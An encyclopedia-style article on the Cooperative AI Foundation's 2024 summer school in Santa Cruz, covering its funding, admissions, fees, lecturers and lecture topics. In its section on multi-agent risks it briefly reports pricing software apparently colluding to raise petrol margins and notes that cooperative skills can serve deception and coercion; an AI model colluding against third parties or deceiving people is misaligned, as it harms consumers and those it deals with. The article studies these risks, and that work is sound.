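# The Cooperative AI Summer School 2024

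## Cooperative AI and the foundation behind the school

The Cooperative AI Summer School 2024 was a residential course for early-career researchers, held in Santa Cruz, California, from 19 to 23 June 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity registered in England and Wales, organised it. CAIF's *Summer School 2024* page, through which people applied, lists the dates and place. Forty-six people attended, according to CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024).

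The 2024 summer school was CAIF's second. The first met in London from 16 to 19 July 2023, according to the call for applications on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list. CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) gives its attendance as around 50.

### Two agents and a lake

Cooperative AI is the study and development of AI systems' ability to cooperate with each other and with people, and to help people cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) defines the field in terms of cooperative intelligence. In its accounts, CAIF defines cooperative intelligence as methods for achieving or improving cooperation with AI systems or with people. On its website, it instead describes cooperative intelligence as a set of skills, and acknowledges that researchers have yet to define those skills fully. The field's central term was therefore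 still somewhat loosely defined when CAIF began teaching it to newcomers.

A small game illustrates the underlying problem. Suppose two companies fish the same lake, and each leaves its decisions to an AI agent told to earn it as much as possible. If both agents hold back, each company earns £6,000 a week. An agent that fishes hard adds £3,000 to its own company's weekly earnings, but it also thins the stock, which costs each company £2,000.

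| | Agent B holds back | Agent B fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A holds back** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 4, B earns 7 |
| **Agent A fishes hard** | A earns 7, B earns 4 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If agent B holds back, agent A earns 6 by holding back and 7 by fishing hard. If B fishes hard, A earns 4 by holding back and 5 by fishing hard. A therefore earns 1 more by fishing hard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both fish hard and earn 5, although each would have earned 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call a game with this structure a Prisoner's Dilemma.

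Each agent did what its owner asked, so the problem remains even if engineers solve alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents can serve their principals well and still come into conflict if those principals want different things.

The trap doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Call the private gain from fishing hard *g* and the damage it does to each company *d*. Each company gains by fishing hard when *g* is greater than *d*, but if both do it, both end up worse off when *g* is less than 2*d*. With *n* companies on the lake, all end up worse off when *g* < *nd*, so self-interest leaves everyone worse off in a wider range of cases as *n* grows. Four companies with the figures above would each end up with 1 instead of 6.

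Much of cooperative AI is about changing such games or the agents in them. A fine of 2 for fishing hard would be enough here. It cuts the 7 to 5 and the lower 5 to 3, which makes holding back the better choice in both columns. But someone has to impose the fine and check the catch. Hammond and colleagues survey possible methods. A system designer can adjust the rewards, or agents can learn to reward one another. Agents might also make commitments that others can verify, perhaps because their code is open to inspection. As of early 2025, researchers had shown the incentive methods working only in fairly simple settings, mostly in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment.

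A stranger proposal applies when the two agents are near-copies, such as two assistants built on the same model. Some decision theorists argue that each agent should hold back because the other will probably make the same choice, which leaves 6–6 and 5–5 as the only realistic outcomes. Critics usually reply that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and that fishing hard still yields 1 more whatever the other does.

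### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm from interactions between AI systems, even if each works as intended on its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is CAIF's main statement on the subject. Its lead author, Lewis Hammond, is the foundation's research director. The report sorts failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

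Miscoordination occurs when agents fail despite sharing a goal. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe conventions, but only if everyone on the road follows the same one. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. They trained one on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull right) and the other on Indian rules (pull left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the experimenters chose conflicting rules, the result is better evidence that competent agents can miscoordinate than of how often they would do so on real roads. The models are also several generations old.

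The report defines conflict broadly, as any case where agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. This includes both war and the overfished lake. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a pollution allowance over repeated rounds. Of the 15 models tested, the best kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so this result is weak evidence about current systems, but the incentive to overuse a shared resource remains.

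In collusion, agents cooperate successfully at others' expense. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that set prices automatically, using data such as competitors' prices and the weather. In the study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with competition. This is the only one of the three examples from a real market. Even here, the collusion is inferred from margins, without having to show that the software "intended" anything.

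Better AI should reduce miscoordination, since more capable agents communicate and predict each other better. According to the report, the other two can't be expected to ease automatically, because the agents' own incentives favour the bad outcome, and more capable agents may pursue those incentives more effectively.

The skills that help agents cooperate can also help them do harm. An agent that understands others well can use that understanding to deceive them, and an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that promotes cooperative skills, acknowledges this on its website. It aims to back work that advances cooperation more than it advances manipulation or coercion, an approach it calls "differential progress". Whether researchers can reliably tell the two apart beforehand is an open problem, and the collusion case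 suggests that even plain cooperation should be checked for whom it harms.

The report setting out this three-part scheme was unfinished when the school met. CAIF had planned to launch it in 2024, still listed it as in progress at the end of that year, and published it on 19 February 2025, according to the foundation's *Blog*. The scheme is thus a guide to how the foundation was coming to see its subject rather than the school's syllabus, although four of the seven advertised lecturers co-wrote the report.

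The risks also lay mostly in the future in 2024. In June 2026, Hammond announced a joint research fund of up to $10 million in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). Hammond wrote that even then, most existing cases involved teams of agents under a single owner. Mixed populations of agents with different owners were only beginning to appear.

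### The foundation and its money

CAIF has been on the charity register since December 2022, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*. English charities must state the purposes on which they may spend money, known as their objects, and CAIF has two. One is to advance education and research for the public benefit, with a focus on cooperative intelligence in AI systems. The other is to protect public safety and health by promoting safe use, development and regulation of AI. A summer school falls under the first. For the second, CAIF makes the indirect argument that a stronger research field should eventually make AI safer.

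The charity averaged six employees in 2024. Hammond ran it jointly with David Norman, the managing director, under a board made up of the five founding trustees, all unpaid. Three of the trustees worked for companies that build or sell the kind of system the charity studies: Allan Dafoe, the chair, was a researcher at Google DeepMind; Dario Amodei was chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The other two were Ruairi Donnelly and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI governance who was also on the school's list of lecturers.

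Nearly all of the Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF) income in 2024 came from one donor, Macroscopic Ventures. In its accounts for that year, CAIF reported receiving $3.0 million from Macroscopic as the 2024 tranche of a four-year, $11.4 million commitment. At about $1.27 to the pound, that is £2.36 million, which matches CAIF's entire grant income for the year. Its total income was £2.37 million.

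A year earlier the Cooperative AI Foundation had credited a four-year commitment of £8.95 million to Polaris Ventures, an earlier name for the same donor. According to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, an entry in the wiki of the effective altruism movement's discussion site, a Swiss nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research began work in 2019 and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022. EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* gives the Center's current name as Macroscopic Ventures. The sums also match, since £8.95 million is about $11.4 million at the same exchange rate, so the two reports appear to describe one commitment in different currencies.

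CAIF's website also describes a larger commitment of $15 million from Macroscopic, which the EA Forum entry dates to May 2021. The four-year sum may be what remained of that pledge, but the accounts do not connect the two.

The donor's interests help explain why a charity for cooperative AI exists. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists reducing existential risks from conflict among the donor's aims, with cooperative AI as an example of how to do it. According to the same entry, the donor's past investments include Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, sat on CAIF's board until March 2025. Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, joined the board that June, a year after the school.

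### Why a school, and why California

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) sees a shortage of people as one of the field's problems. Its strategy lists four activities under research capacity: direct funding, events that connect established researchers, support for early-career researchers through the summer school and a mentoring programme, and an online curriculum for newcomers. CAIF intends people to start with an introduction to the subject, attend a few days of lectures and make contacts, and then go on to a PhD or job in cooperative AI research. In autumn 2024 it added a PhD fellowship and chose 16 fellows from 150 applicants.

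The foundation's grantmaking in 2024 lends the strategy some support. The foundation had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research funding that year if it received enough good proposals. It received just over 350 applications and funded three, worth £657,000 in total, with two more under revision. Even including fellowships, its recorded grant spending was about £1.03 million. Either a shortage of people able to write strong proposals on the subject or a vague call for proposals could explain this. CAIF seems to have suspected both, since for 2025 it tightened its description of what it wanted and opened a separate track for early-career applicants. Most of these figures date from after the school, so they cannot have prompted it.

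CAIF also wanted to record lectures for its YouTube channel and to become better known as the place to look for material on cooperative AI.

The school moved from London to Santa Cruz because the Cooperative AI Foundation alternates its location between Europe and the United States, as the foundation explains in its 2024 accounts. It gives no reason for alternating or for choosing Santa Cruz. The school returned to England in 2025, but the 2026 school was in Canada.

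CAIF also held a separate event in Santa Cruz in 2024, the Cooperative AI retreat. This annual, invitation-only meeting for senior researchers lasts about three days, and CAIF chooses the guests to suit that year's aims. In 2024 the retreat had 38 participants, up from around 30 in 2023, and the school had 46. The retreat is meant to help people already in the field set priorities and start collaborations, while the school teaches people entering it. Most respondents to the retreat's survey said it helped start new projects or collaborations, and a clear majority said it clarified their research priorities. CAIF did not publish the number of respondents.

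## Admission, participants and cost

CAIF recruited participants through an open application. On 3 April 2024, eleven weeks before the opening reception, the EA Forum user reddington (2024) announced in *Apply to the Cooperative AI Summer School!* that applications were open. The user named five confirmed lecturers, promised a schedule soon and mentioned that financial support was available. Applications closed at the end of 26 April.

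Applicants to the Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF) Cooperative AI Summer School 2024 uploaded a CV and wrote two answers of up to 200 words each, one on why they wanted to learn more about cooperative AI and the other on which challenges they thought most important for the field to solve. Students also gave their degree subject and university. CAIF did not ask for references or a writing sample. Applying therefore took little effort, but reviewers had little information beyond the CV and the two short answers. The question about challenges was probably the more useful of the two, since it is hard to answer well without having read something about the field.

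CAIF also invited applicants to state whether they belonged to a group underrepresented in AI, giving gender, ethnicity and disability as examples. The remaining questions were mostly practical, such as T-shirt size. CAIF also asked for permission to store applicants' details for up to seven years in a database it was building of people in the field, which could include applicants it rejected.

CAIF promised decisions by 10 May, which gave it two weeks to read the applications and left successful applicants 40 days to arrange their travel to California. This was plenty of time for citizens of countries in the US Visa Waiver Program, who needed only an online authorisation costing $21. Everyone else from abroad had to apply for a visa, and CAIF provided a supporting letter if they needed one. CAIF gave applicants to the 2025 school three months' notice, which it said was to leave time for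 visas, so it may have found the 2024 timetable too tight.

The refund terms added to the risk. Participants could get half the fee back if they cancelled at least 30 days before the start, but had no right to a refund after that. The deadline was 20 May, only ten days after the last offers were due. CAIF could refund the whole fee if it found a replacement, but its terms made no exception for people whose visas did not arrive.

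### Two sets of selection criteria

It is less clear how CAIF chose among the applicants. Its page for the 2024 school now lists five criteria: an applicant's likely impact, interest in cooperative AI, career stage, views on which problems the field should tackle first, and likely contribution to the group. But this text may have been written for the 2025 school. It refers to "the past two years" of applications, although CAIF had run only one school by April 2024. The same wording appears in CAIF's *Summer School 2025*, where a reference to two earlier years makes sense.

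On both pages, CAIF also promises a full schedule by early April, when it would be making offers. That timing cannot be right for 2024, when applications were open until 26 April, but it fits 2025, when CAIF promised decisions by 10 April. Most likely, CAIF rewrote some shared text for the 2025 round, which also changed the 2024 page. If so, the five criteria may not be the ones it used in 2024.

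An older version of the Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school page is probably a better guide. It combines the 2023 fees with the June 2024 dates and advice on entering the United States, so CAIF seems to have been partway through updating it. In this version, CAIF expects applicants to have a basic grounding in AI and the relevant mathematics. If the school is oversubscribed, it gives priority to people with the strongest evidence of interest in cooperative AI, people already in graduate study or relevant work, and people from underrepresented backgrounds. Between otherwise equal candidates, it favours those who could not attend past schools or might be unable to attend future ones, for instance because of the location. CAIF probably wrote or revised this list for 2024, since it refers to past schools and the first was in July 2023.

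The 2024 form matches parts of both lists:

| Information on the 2024 form | Older priorities | Five later criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for interest in cooperative AI | Evidence of interest | Motivation and engagement |
| Most important challenges for the field | None | Prioritisation of challenges |
| CV, degree subject and university | Graduate study or relevant work | Timing and career stage fit |
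| Membership of an underrepresented group | Underrepresented background | None |
| No specific question | Ability to attend in other years | Potential for impact; contribution to the group |

In 2024, reviewers may therefore already have been judging answers about the field's challenges, which CAIF later made a named criterion. The choice of list matters more for diversity, because the older priorities directly favoured applicants from underrepresented backgrounds. The five later criteria do not include this, although CAIF continued to encourage such applicants. CAIF gives no weights for either list.

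The 2024 school was almost certainly oversubscribed. In the later text, CAIF writes that it received many more applications than it had places in the past two years. That period includes 2024 whether CAIF wrote the text for the 2025 round or the 2026 one.

### The 46 participants

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 accounts give application totals for its PhD fellowship and research grants, but only an attendance figure for the summer school. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) gives no application total for the school either. The school's acceptance rate therefore cannot be calculated or compared with that of the fellowship, which accepted about one applicant in nine.

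Most of the 46 attendees were students who had just started a PhD in a related subject or hoped to start one soon. They are a sensible group for a charity that wants more researchers in its field, because many people at that stage have not chosen a thesis topic. Admitting them also makes the school's influence harder to judge. If CAIF favoured applicants who already showed a strong interest in cooperative AI, some would probably have entered the field anyway.

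"Most" could mean anywhere from 24 to 45 people. Neither the accounts nor Tilli's summary breaks the group down by country, discipline or gender, so there is no way to check whether the priority for underrepresented backgrounds changed who came. CAIF had advertised the school to people in AI, computer science and "related disciplines", and for 2025 it added sociology and economics as examples. That change is only weak evidence that the earlier groups had been more technical than CAIF wanted.

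The 2024 group was close to the usual size. Around 50 people attended in 2023, and 45 attended in Toronto in 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). The 2025 school was larger, with over 65 participants, according to the Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025).

### What participants paid

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) charged students and independent researchers $350, and faculty and other working professionals $700. The fee included a hotel room for four nights, all breakfasts and lunches, and dinner on the first evening. Participants paid for their own travel, any visa, and dinner on the other three nights. CAIF could not award academic credit, but it offered a certificate of participation that a university might accept for credit.

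In 2023 the fees were £249 and £499, including three hotel nights. At $1.27 to the pound, the student fee was about $316. The 2024 student fee was about 11% higher, but the stay was a third longer, so the price per night fell from about $105 to $87.50.

Applicants could ask for a waiver of the registration fee if they had no institution or employer able to cover it, regardless of their own income. CAIF required a letter of support from an academic supervisor "or equivalent". Allowing an equivalent mattered for these applicants because those still hoping to start a PhD might not have a supervisor.

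Applicants requested the waiver on the application form. CAIF wrote that it did not want lack of funding to prevent anyone from attending, but it did not say whether reviewers could see the request when choosing whom to admit. Some universities and scholarship schemes hide this information from reviewers so that it cannot count against poorer applicants.

For people coming from far away, the fee was probably the smaller part of the cost. If a student flew from London for $900, paid $21 for the travel authorisation and spent $25 on each of the three dinners, the trip would cost $1,346 including the $350 fee. A fee waiver would cover only about a quarter of that, and the student would still have to pay $996.

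CAIF offered to discuss further help, for example with flights, if applicants asked. It published no budget or upper limit for this help, which may have put off people who could not tell whether asking was worthwhile. For 2025 it announced bursaries for travel, visas and food.

It is also unclear how much CAIF contributed to participants' flights in 2024. Its accounts record £706 in grants "to support conference attendance", which may be unrelated to the school. Its spending on travel and subsistence rose from £5,416 in 2023 to £22,114 in 2024, but the accounts do not separate participants' travel from staff travel.

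### What the school cost CAIF

At least 17 of the 46 participants appear to have paid less than the full fee. If all 46 had paid the student rate, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) would have collected $16,100, or about £12,700. But CAIF's 2024 accounts show only £8,165 of income apart from the grant from Macroscopic Ventures, made up of £7,038 of "event funding" and £1,127 of "other income". Even if all of that came from the school, it would cover no more than 29 full student fees.

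Fees more likely fall under event funding alone. At the same exchange rate, £7,038 is about $8,940, enough for 25 full fees at the rate for students and independent researchers. Professionals were charged twice as much, so each one who paid in full lowers that maximum by two. If no professionals paid in full, at least 21 of the 46 paid less than the full fee. If five did, at most 15 people paid the full student rate, and at least 26 paid less than the full fee.

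These inferences hold only if CAIF recorded fees as income. If it instead subtracted them from the cost of the event, the income figures provide no evidence about waivers. The accounts contain no explanation of which method CAIF used.

In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) recorded £21,393 of event funding, although 50 student fees would have come to only £12,450. Fees alone would have reached the recorded figure only if about 36 of roughly 50 participants had paid the professional rate and nobody had received a waiver, which is hard to believe of a school for early-career researchers. The 2023 total probably included money for other events, such as a workshop on AI for institutions or a contest that CAIF ran with Google DeepMind and MIT. If the 2024 total of £7,038 also included money for other events, the school brought in less than that and even fewer people paid in full.

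CAIF's direct spending on events, excluding staff pay, rose from £148,313 in 2023 to £249,931 in 2024. The accounts do not divide the 2024 sum between the school, the retreat and CAIF's other events, which included the Concordia Contest, a competition to build cooperative language-model agents. The school's total cost and cost per participant are therefore unknown.

Even so, CAIF almost certainly subsidised the school heavily. £7,038 spread over 46 people and four nights is about $49 per person per night, which would hardly cover a hotel room in a Californian seaside town in June, let alone meals. Macroscopic's grant presumably covered most of the rest.

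Waivers made little difference to CAIF's finances. If everyone had paid the student rate, it would have received about £5,600 more than its recorded event funding, or around 2% of what it spent on events. CAIF has not explained why it charged a fee. Two plausible reasons are that a fee lets universities and employers contribute where they can, and that people are more likely to turn up if they have paid and would lose the money by cancelling late.

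## What was taught, and by whom

The school consisted mostly of lectures, each about an hour long. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) advertised a programme covering the "foundations" of cooperative AI (its aims, main concepts and theory) and its "frontiers", such as recent work on language models and multi-agent reinforcement learning. It also promised participants a chance to share their own work.

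Every slot in the timetable on CAIF's page for the school is still marked "TBC". An older version of the page has a timetable with June 2024 dates, but it lists the speakers from the 2023 school. The order of the 2024 lectures is therefore unknown.

Eight recorded lectures probably come from the school, and the five with known lengths run from 55 to 59 minutes. If the other three are about as long, all eight would take less than eight hours, or about two and a half hours on each of the three full days between the Wednesday reception and the final Sunday. That would leave a lot of time for discussion and participants' own work, unless CAIF also held sessions it did not record.

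### Reading before the school

CAIF assigned parts of its online curriculum as preparatory reading. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cooperative AI Course* (2024), a directory entry from that autumn, lists eight sessions. Three are optional background sessions on game theory, machine learning, and AI safety, ethics and governance. The other five cover what cooperative AI is, the capabilities and dispositions that make up cooperative intelligence, differential progress, norms and institutions, and the use of AI to improve human cooperation.

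Participants probably did not have to read the whole curriculum, which the training organisation BlueDot Impact hosts. *Unit 4*, on what cooperative AI is, and *Unit 7*, on norms and institutions, each contain 1 hour 40 minutes of core material. At that rate, the five main sessions would take more than eight hours. CAIF's accounts do not list the parts it assigned. The current reading lists are not a reliable guide, because *Unit 4* now includes the report on multi-agent risks that CAIF published eight months after the school.

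Judging by their titles, none of the eight lectures was a general introduction to the field, so participants may have had to learn much of the "foundations" from the reading curriculum, even though it had a supporting role.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has since reworked the material into an eight-week online course that takes 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week and includes weekly discussion groups. The 2026 version, described in CAIF's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, includes game theory in its main sequence and has sessions on large systems of agents and on ways the work could backfire.

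### Seven names on the list, eight recordings

CAIF advertised seven speakers. Four of them, Noam Brown, Michael Dennis, Edward Hughes and Nisarg Shah, had also been on the 2023 programme, but CAIF promised new topics for 2024.

The recordings on CAIF's YouTube channel are better evidence of who taught than the list, since someone on the list may not have lectured. Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, has entries for the recordings. Its entry *Normative Intelligence*, for example, links Gillian Hadfield's lecture to the 2024 school.

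| Speaker | Affiliation in 2024 | Lecture | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Hughes | Google DeepMind | Neuro-Symbolic Methods for Open-Ended Cooperative AI | Unknown |
| Noam Brown | OpenAI | Self-Play | 56 |
| Fei Fang | Carnegie Mellon University | Game Theory and Machine Learning for Addressing Societal Challenges | 56 |
| Nisarg Shah | University of Toronto | Achieving Cooperative Outcomes in Mixed Settings | 58 |
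| Joseph Halpern | Cornell University | Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory (probably at the school) | Unknown |
| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins University by December | Normative Intelligence | Unknown |
| Michael Dennis | Google DeepMind | Unsupervised Environment Design | 59 |
| Rachel Freedman | University of California, Berkeley | Computational Social Choice and AI Value Learning | 55 |

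Freedman was not among the seven advertised speakers, but Class Central's *Computational Social Choice and AI Value Learning* places her lecture at the school. Class Central's *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* shows that Halpern's lecture is on CAIF's channel but does not mention the school. He probably gave it there, since CAIF advertised him for 2024 and his name is not on the 2023 programme.

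Hadfield, also a CAIF trustee, changed universities around this time. She directed an institute at the University of Toronto until 2023. In December 2024, she, Leibo and colleagues had a tutorial at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines*. Its slides give her affiliation as Johns Hopkins.

Class Central's descriptions mostly repeat the speakers' biographies, so little is recorded about three of the lectures beyond their topics. In their research generally, Fang combines game theory with machine learning for problems in security, sustainability and transport, Hughes connects multi-agent reinforcement learning with sociology and economics, and Shah studies fairness in voting and in dividing resources. Shah also co-developed Spliddit, a free website that has helped more than 250,000 people divide things fairly. The "mixed settings"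 in his lecture's title are probably ones where people's interests partly agree and partly conflict, as on the fishing lake.

### Hadfield: how a group enforces its rules

A fine can save the overfished lake, but someone has to impose it. Hadfield studies how human groups impose such penalties, often without police or courts. She has set out the theory in papers since well before the school and in a talk a year after it, *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025). Her 2024 lecture may have differed in detail.

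Hadfield's theory starts with a group sorting actions into acceptable and unacceptable, and she uses "normative" to mean only this labelling. In a small group, people do it by talking, for instance about whether a colleague was wrong to leave the milk out. As groups grow and meet new situations, they need elders or courts to settle disagreements. Hadfield counts all of these as institutions, including the conversation about the milk, as long as they follow a predictable pattern.

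Ordinary members then enforce the labels. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) calls this third-party punishment, because the people who punish need not be the victims. The punishment can range from a disapproving remark to expulsion from the group.

The lake example shows why classification and enforcement depend on each other. Suppose four companies fish there, and fishing hard still earns a company £1,000 a week more than holding back. Any company can refuse to share its ice and fuel with an offender, which costs the offender £500 a week and the refusing company £100. If all three other companies refuse, the offender loses £1,500 and would have done better to hold back. If only two refuse, it loses £1,000 and breaks even, so a single company that sees nothing wrong with fishing hard is enough to remove the deterrent. In general, *k* punishers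 who each impose a loss of *s* deter an offence only if *ks* exceeds the gain from it.

Each company also needs a reason to spend its own £100 on punishing. Hadfield argues that those who fail to punish can expect to be punished themselves. A single refusal would cost a company £500, more than the £100 it saved by not punishing. This works only if the companies agree on what deserves punishment, so they need a common source to consult, such as a council of skippers. On Hadfield's account, the council's authority is simply that everyone knows everyone else will follow its rulings when deciding whom to punish.

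An AI agent that joins such a group has to work out what the group punishes and whose rulings count. Hadfield calls this ability normative competence. She contrasts it with two common ways of aligning AI, which are training a model on people's preferences and giving it written principles to follow. A fixed list of norms soon becomes inadequate because norms vary between groups and change over time. A written constitution has a similar weakness, since phrases such as "due process" mean little without an institution that settles disputes about them.

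*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues by analogy with contracts. No contract covers everything, and people fill the gaps with what their community expects. A removal worker paid by the box knows not to knock over a vase on the way to the door, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded for each box would need to learn that people would condemn this, and weigh that against its reward. The paper treats learning to predict such reactions as a separate research problem from learning what people prefer.

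Agents in these experiments have gradually had to work out more for themselves. In the 2020 silly-rules work, the environment showed agents which acts were punishable, and they had to learn to comply and to punish. *Normative Modules* (2024), which appeared a month before the school, places an agent built on a language model in an established group, and this newcomer has to learn which institution the group treats as authoritative. *NormGym* (2026) also gives the newcomer its own task to complete while it infers a hidden rule from how others act and what gets punished.

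For example, suppose a newcomer is considering three rules about a town square: never cross it, never cross it after dark, or never cross it twice in a row. Someone crosses by day and nobody objects, which counts against the first rule. Then someone crosses once after dark and the others object, which fits the second rule but not the third. In real groups, the lack of objection to the daytime crossing would be weaker evidence, because people often let offences pass.

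Arbitrary rules like these are useful tests because a language model can't guess them from its training data. It could guess that a group shares food, but not that the group has a rule about crossing a square. Hadfield calls these "silly rules". They don't directly affect anyone's welfare, but she argues that they help groups keep their other rules in force. One plausible reason is that they give members more practice at punishing violations and more chances to see that others will punish too.

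One obvious doubt about the programme is whether agents need a special module at all. In 2025 Hadfield's normative module was still a fairly simple set of prompts that told a language model to attend to what others punished, and she called it an open question whether models could manage without it. The other obvious doubt is moral, because *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* calls for AI to read a community's norms "whatever its content", and some communities have cruel norms. An agent that can predict what a group will punish still needs some other basis for deciding when to refuse to go along.

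### Freedman: when preferences do not add up

Hadfield also argues that a society's institutions do more than add up individual preferences. Freedman's lecture was about how to add up those preferences. Social choice theory studies ways to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and computational social choice also studies how hard those methods are to compute. According to Class Central, Freedman's research includes flaws in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer.

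A standard puzzle in social choice theory shows how the two subjects meet. Suppose three people rank three answers from a chatbot:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | A | B | C |
| **Ben** | B | C | A |
| **Chloe** | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer answer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each comparison has a majority, but the three majorities form a cycle. RLHF usually gives each answer a single score. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. More data from the same three people would not help. The developer has to choose a rule for combining their views, and different rules can favour different people.

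### Halpern: doing without a referee

Halpern gave a talk with nearly the same title at Oxford on 6 June 2024, 13 days before the school began. The Oxford abstract, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Halpern, 2024), is the best guide to his lecture at the school.

Researchers in distributed computing, who study how separate machines complete a joint task, usually divide the machines into good ones that follow the protocol and bad ones that disrupt it as much as they can. Game theorists usually assume that everyone acts in their own interest. A large system of AI agents may well contain both selfish and malicious agents, so Halpern combines the two approaches. He calls a strategy (*k*, *t*)-robust if it withstands coalitions of up to *k* self-interested agents and up to *t* malicious ones.

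The main problem is how to replace a trusted mediator. Suppose the companies on the lake want to know their total catch, but none will reveal its own. A mediator could collect the figures in private and announce the sum. The companies can also compute the sum without a mediator. Each splits its figure into random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each company then adds up the parts it holds and announces the result. These results sum to the total catch, and no company has seen another's figure.

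This simple version fails if one company announces a false number or if enough of them pool what they have received. Preventing this requires spreading extra copies of the information over more agents, so Halpern's results concern how many agents a group needs. One known result is that more than 3*k* + 3*t* agents are enough to guard against *k* selfish agents and *t* malicious ones, if the agents can send each other private messages that arrive on time. With one selfish agent and one malicious one, seven agents would be enough.

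Economists call such conversation cheap talk, because messages are free to send and bind nobody. The result is attractive for AI agents with different owners, who may not agree on a mediator. But a company can still lie about its catch, as it could to a mediator, and someone has to estimate *k* and *t* in advance. If many of the agents are copies of one model, a single flaw could make them all malicious at once.

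### Brown and Dennis: what an agent should practise on

Brown lectured on self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. He co-created Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit poker, and Pluribus, the first to do so with several players.

Self-play works especially well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a program that finds an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent, provided the players take turns in each position. There is no such guarantee when agents need to cooperate. Two copies of a driving agent can learn to avoid each other by keeping left, but they could still crash into an agent that learned to keep right. An agent for the real world therefore needs to train with more varied partners than copies of itself.

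Dennis lectured on unsupervised environment design, a field he helped pioneer, in which one program (the setter) creates varied training environments for another (the solver). A person decides what can vary, such as the walls of a maze, and the setter chooses each layout.

The hard part is deciding what the setter should aim for. Random layouts are often too easy or pointless. A setter that tries to make the solver score as badly as possible will soon build mazes with no way out. One successful alternative is to look for high regret, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's score. Take an agent's results in three mazes:

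| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Winding path | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A setter that minimizes the agent's score chooses the walled-off maze, where there is nothing to learn, while one that maximizes regret chooses the winding path, where the agent could gain five points. If the agent trains there until it scores 7.5, regret falls to 0.5, and the setter has to look for a new weakness. The difficulty therefore rises with the agent's ability, without a person planning the lessons.

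The idea comes from decision theory. Minimax regret favours the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, so it ignores failures that nobody could have avoided. A cautious agent might instead choose the strategy with the best worst-case score, but that standard can't separate a skilled agent from a useless one, because every strategy scores 0 in the walled-off maze. If the setter and solver reach a point where neither can do better by changing its strategy, the solver has a minimax regret strategy.

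In practice the best achievable score is usually unknown. One solution is to train a second solver and estimate regret as the gap between the two solvers' scores. If the second solver scores 6 on the winding path, the estimated regret is 3, but the true regret is 5. If it also scores 3, the estimate is zero and the setter overlooks a maze that both solvers need to practise.

Even a perfect measure of regret can mislead the setter. If 12 points lie behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one, the best achievable score is 12, but the agent can only guess and will average 6. Its regret stays at 6 however long it trains, so the setter would keep choosing the doors over the winding path, which has a regret of only 5.

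For cooperative AI, the setter could vary the solver's partners as well as the walls, so that a driving agent meets some who keep left and others who keep right. This extension is difficult. Eighteen months after the school, Dennis (2025), in *Open-Ended Discovery via Setter-Solver Games*, was still working on how to take setter-solver training beyond the kind of self-play used to train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. By then he also saw wider uses for it, including training AI to write code and use computers.

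## Results and later changes

The main published result of the 2024 school comes from a survey of attendees. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) reports in its accounts that 74% said the school had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Tilli repeats the figure in a March 2025 summary of CAIF's first impact report. The auditors gave no assurance on this part of the accounts, so the figure depends on CAIF's own reporting.

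### How many people 74% represents

If all 46 attendees answered, 74% is 34 people. But neither the accounts nor Tilli's summary gives the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) may also be using "attendees" loosely. In reporting the survey from its 2024 retreat, it attributes the same view to most "respondents" in one passage and most "participants" in another.

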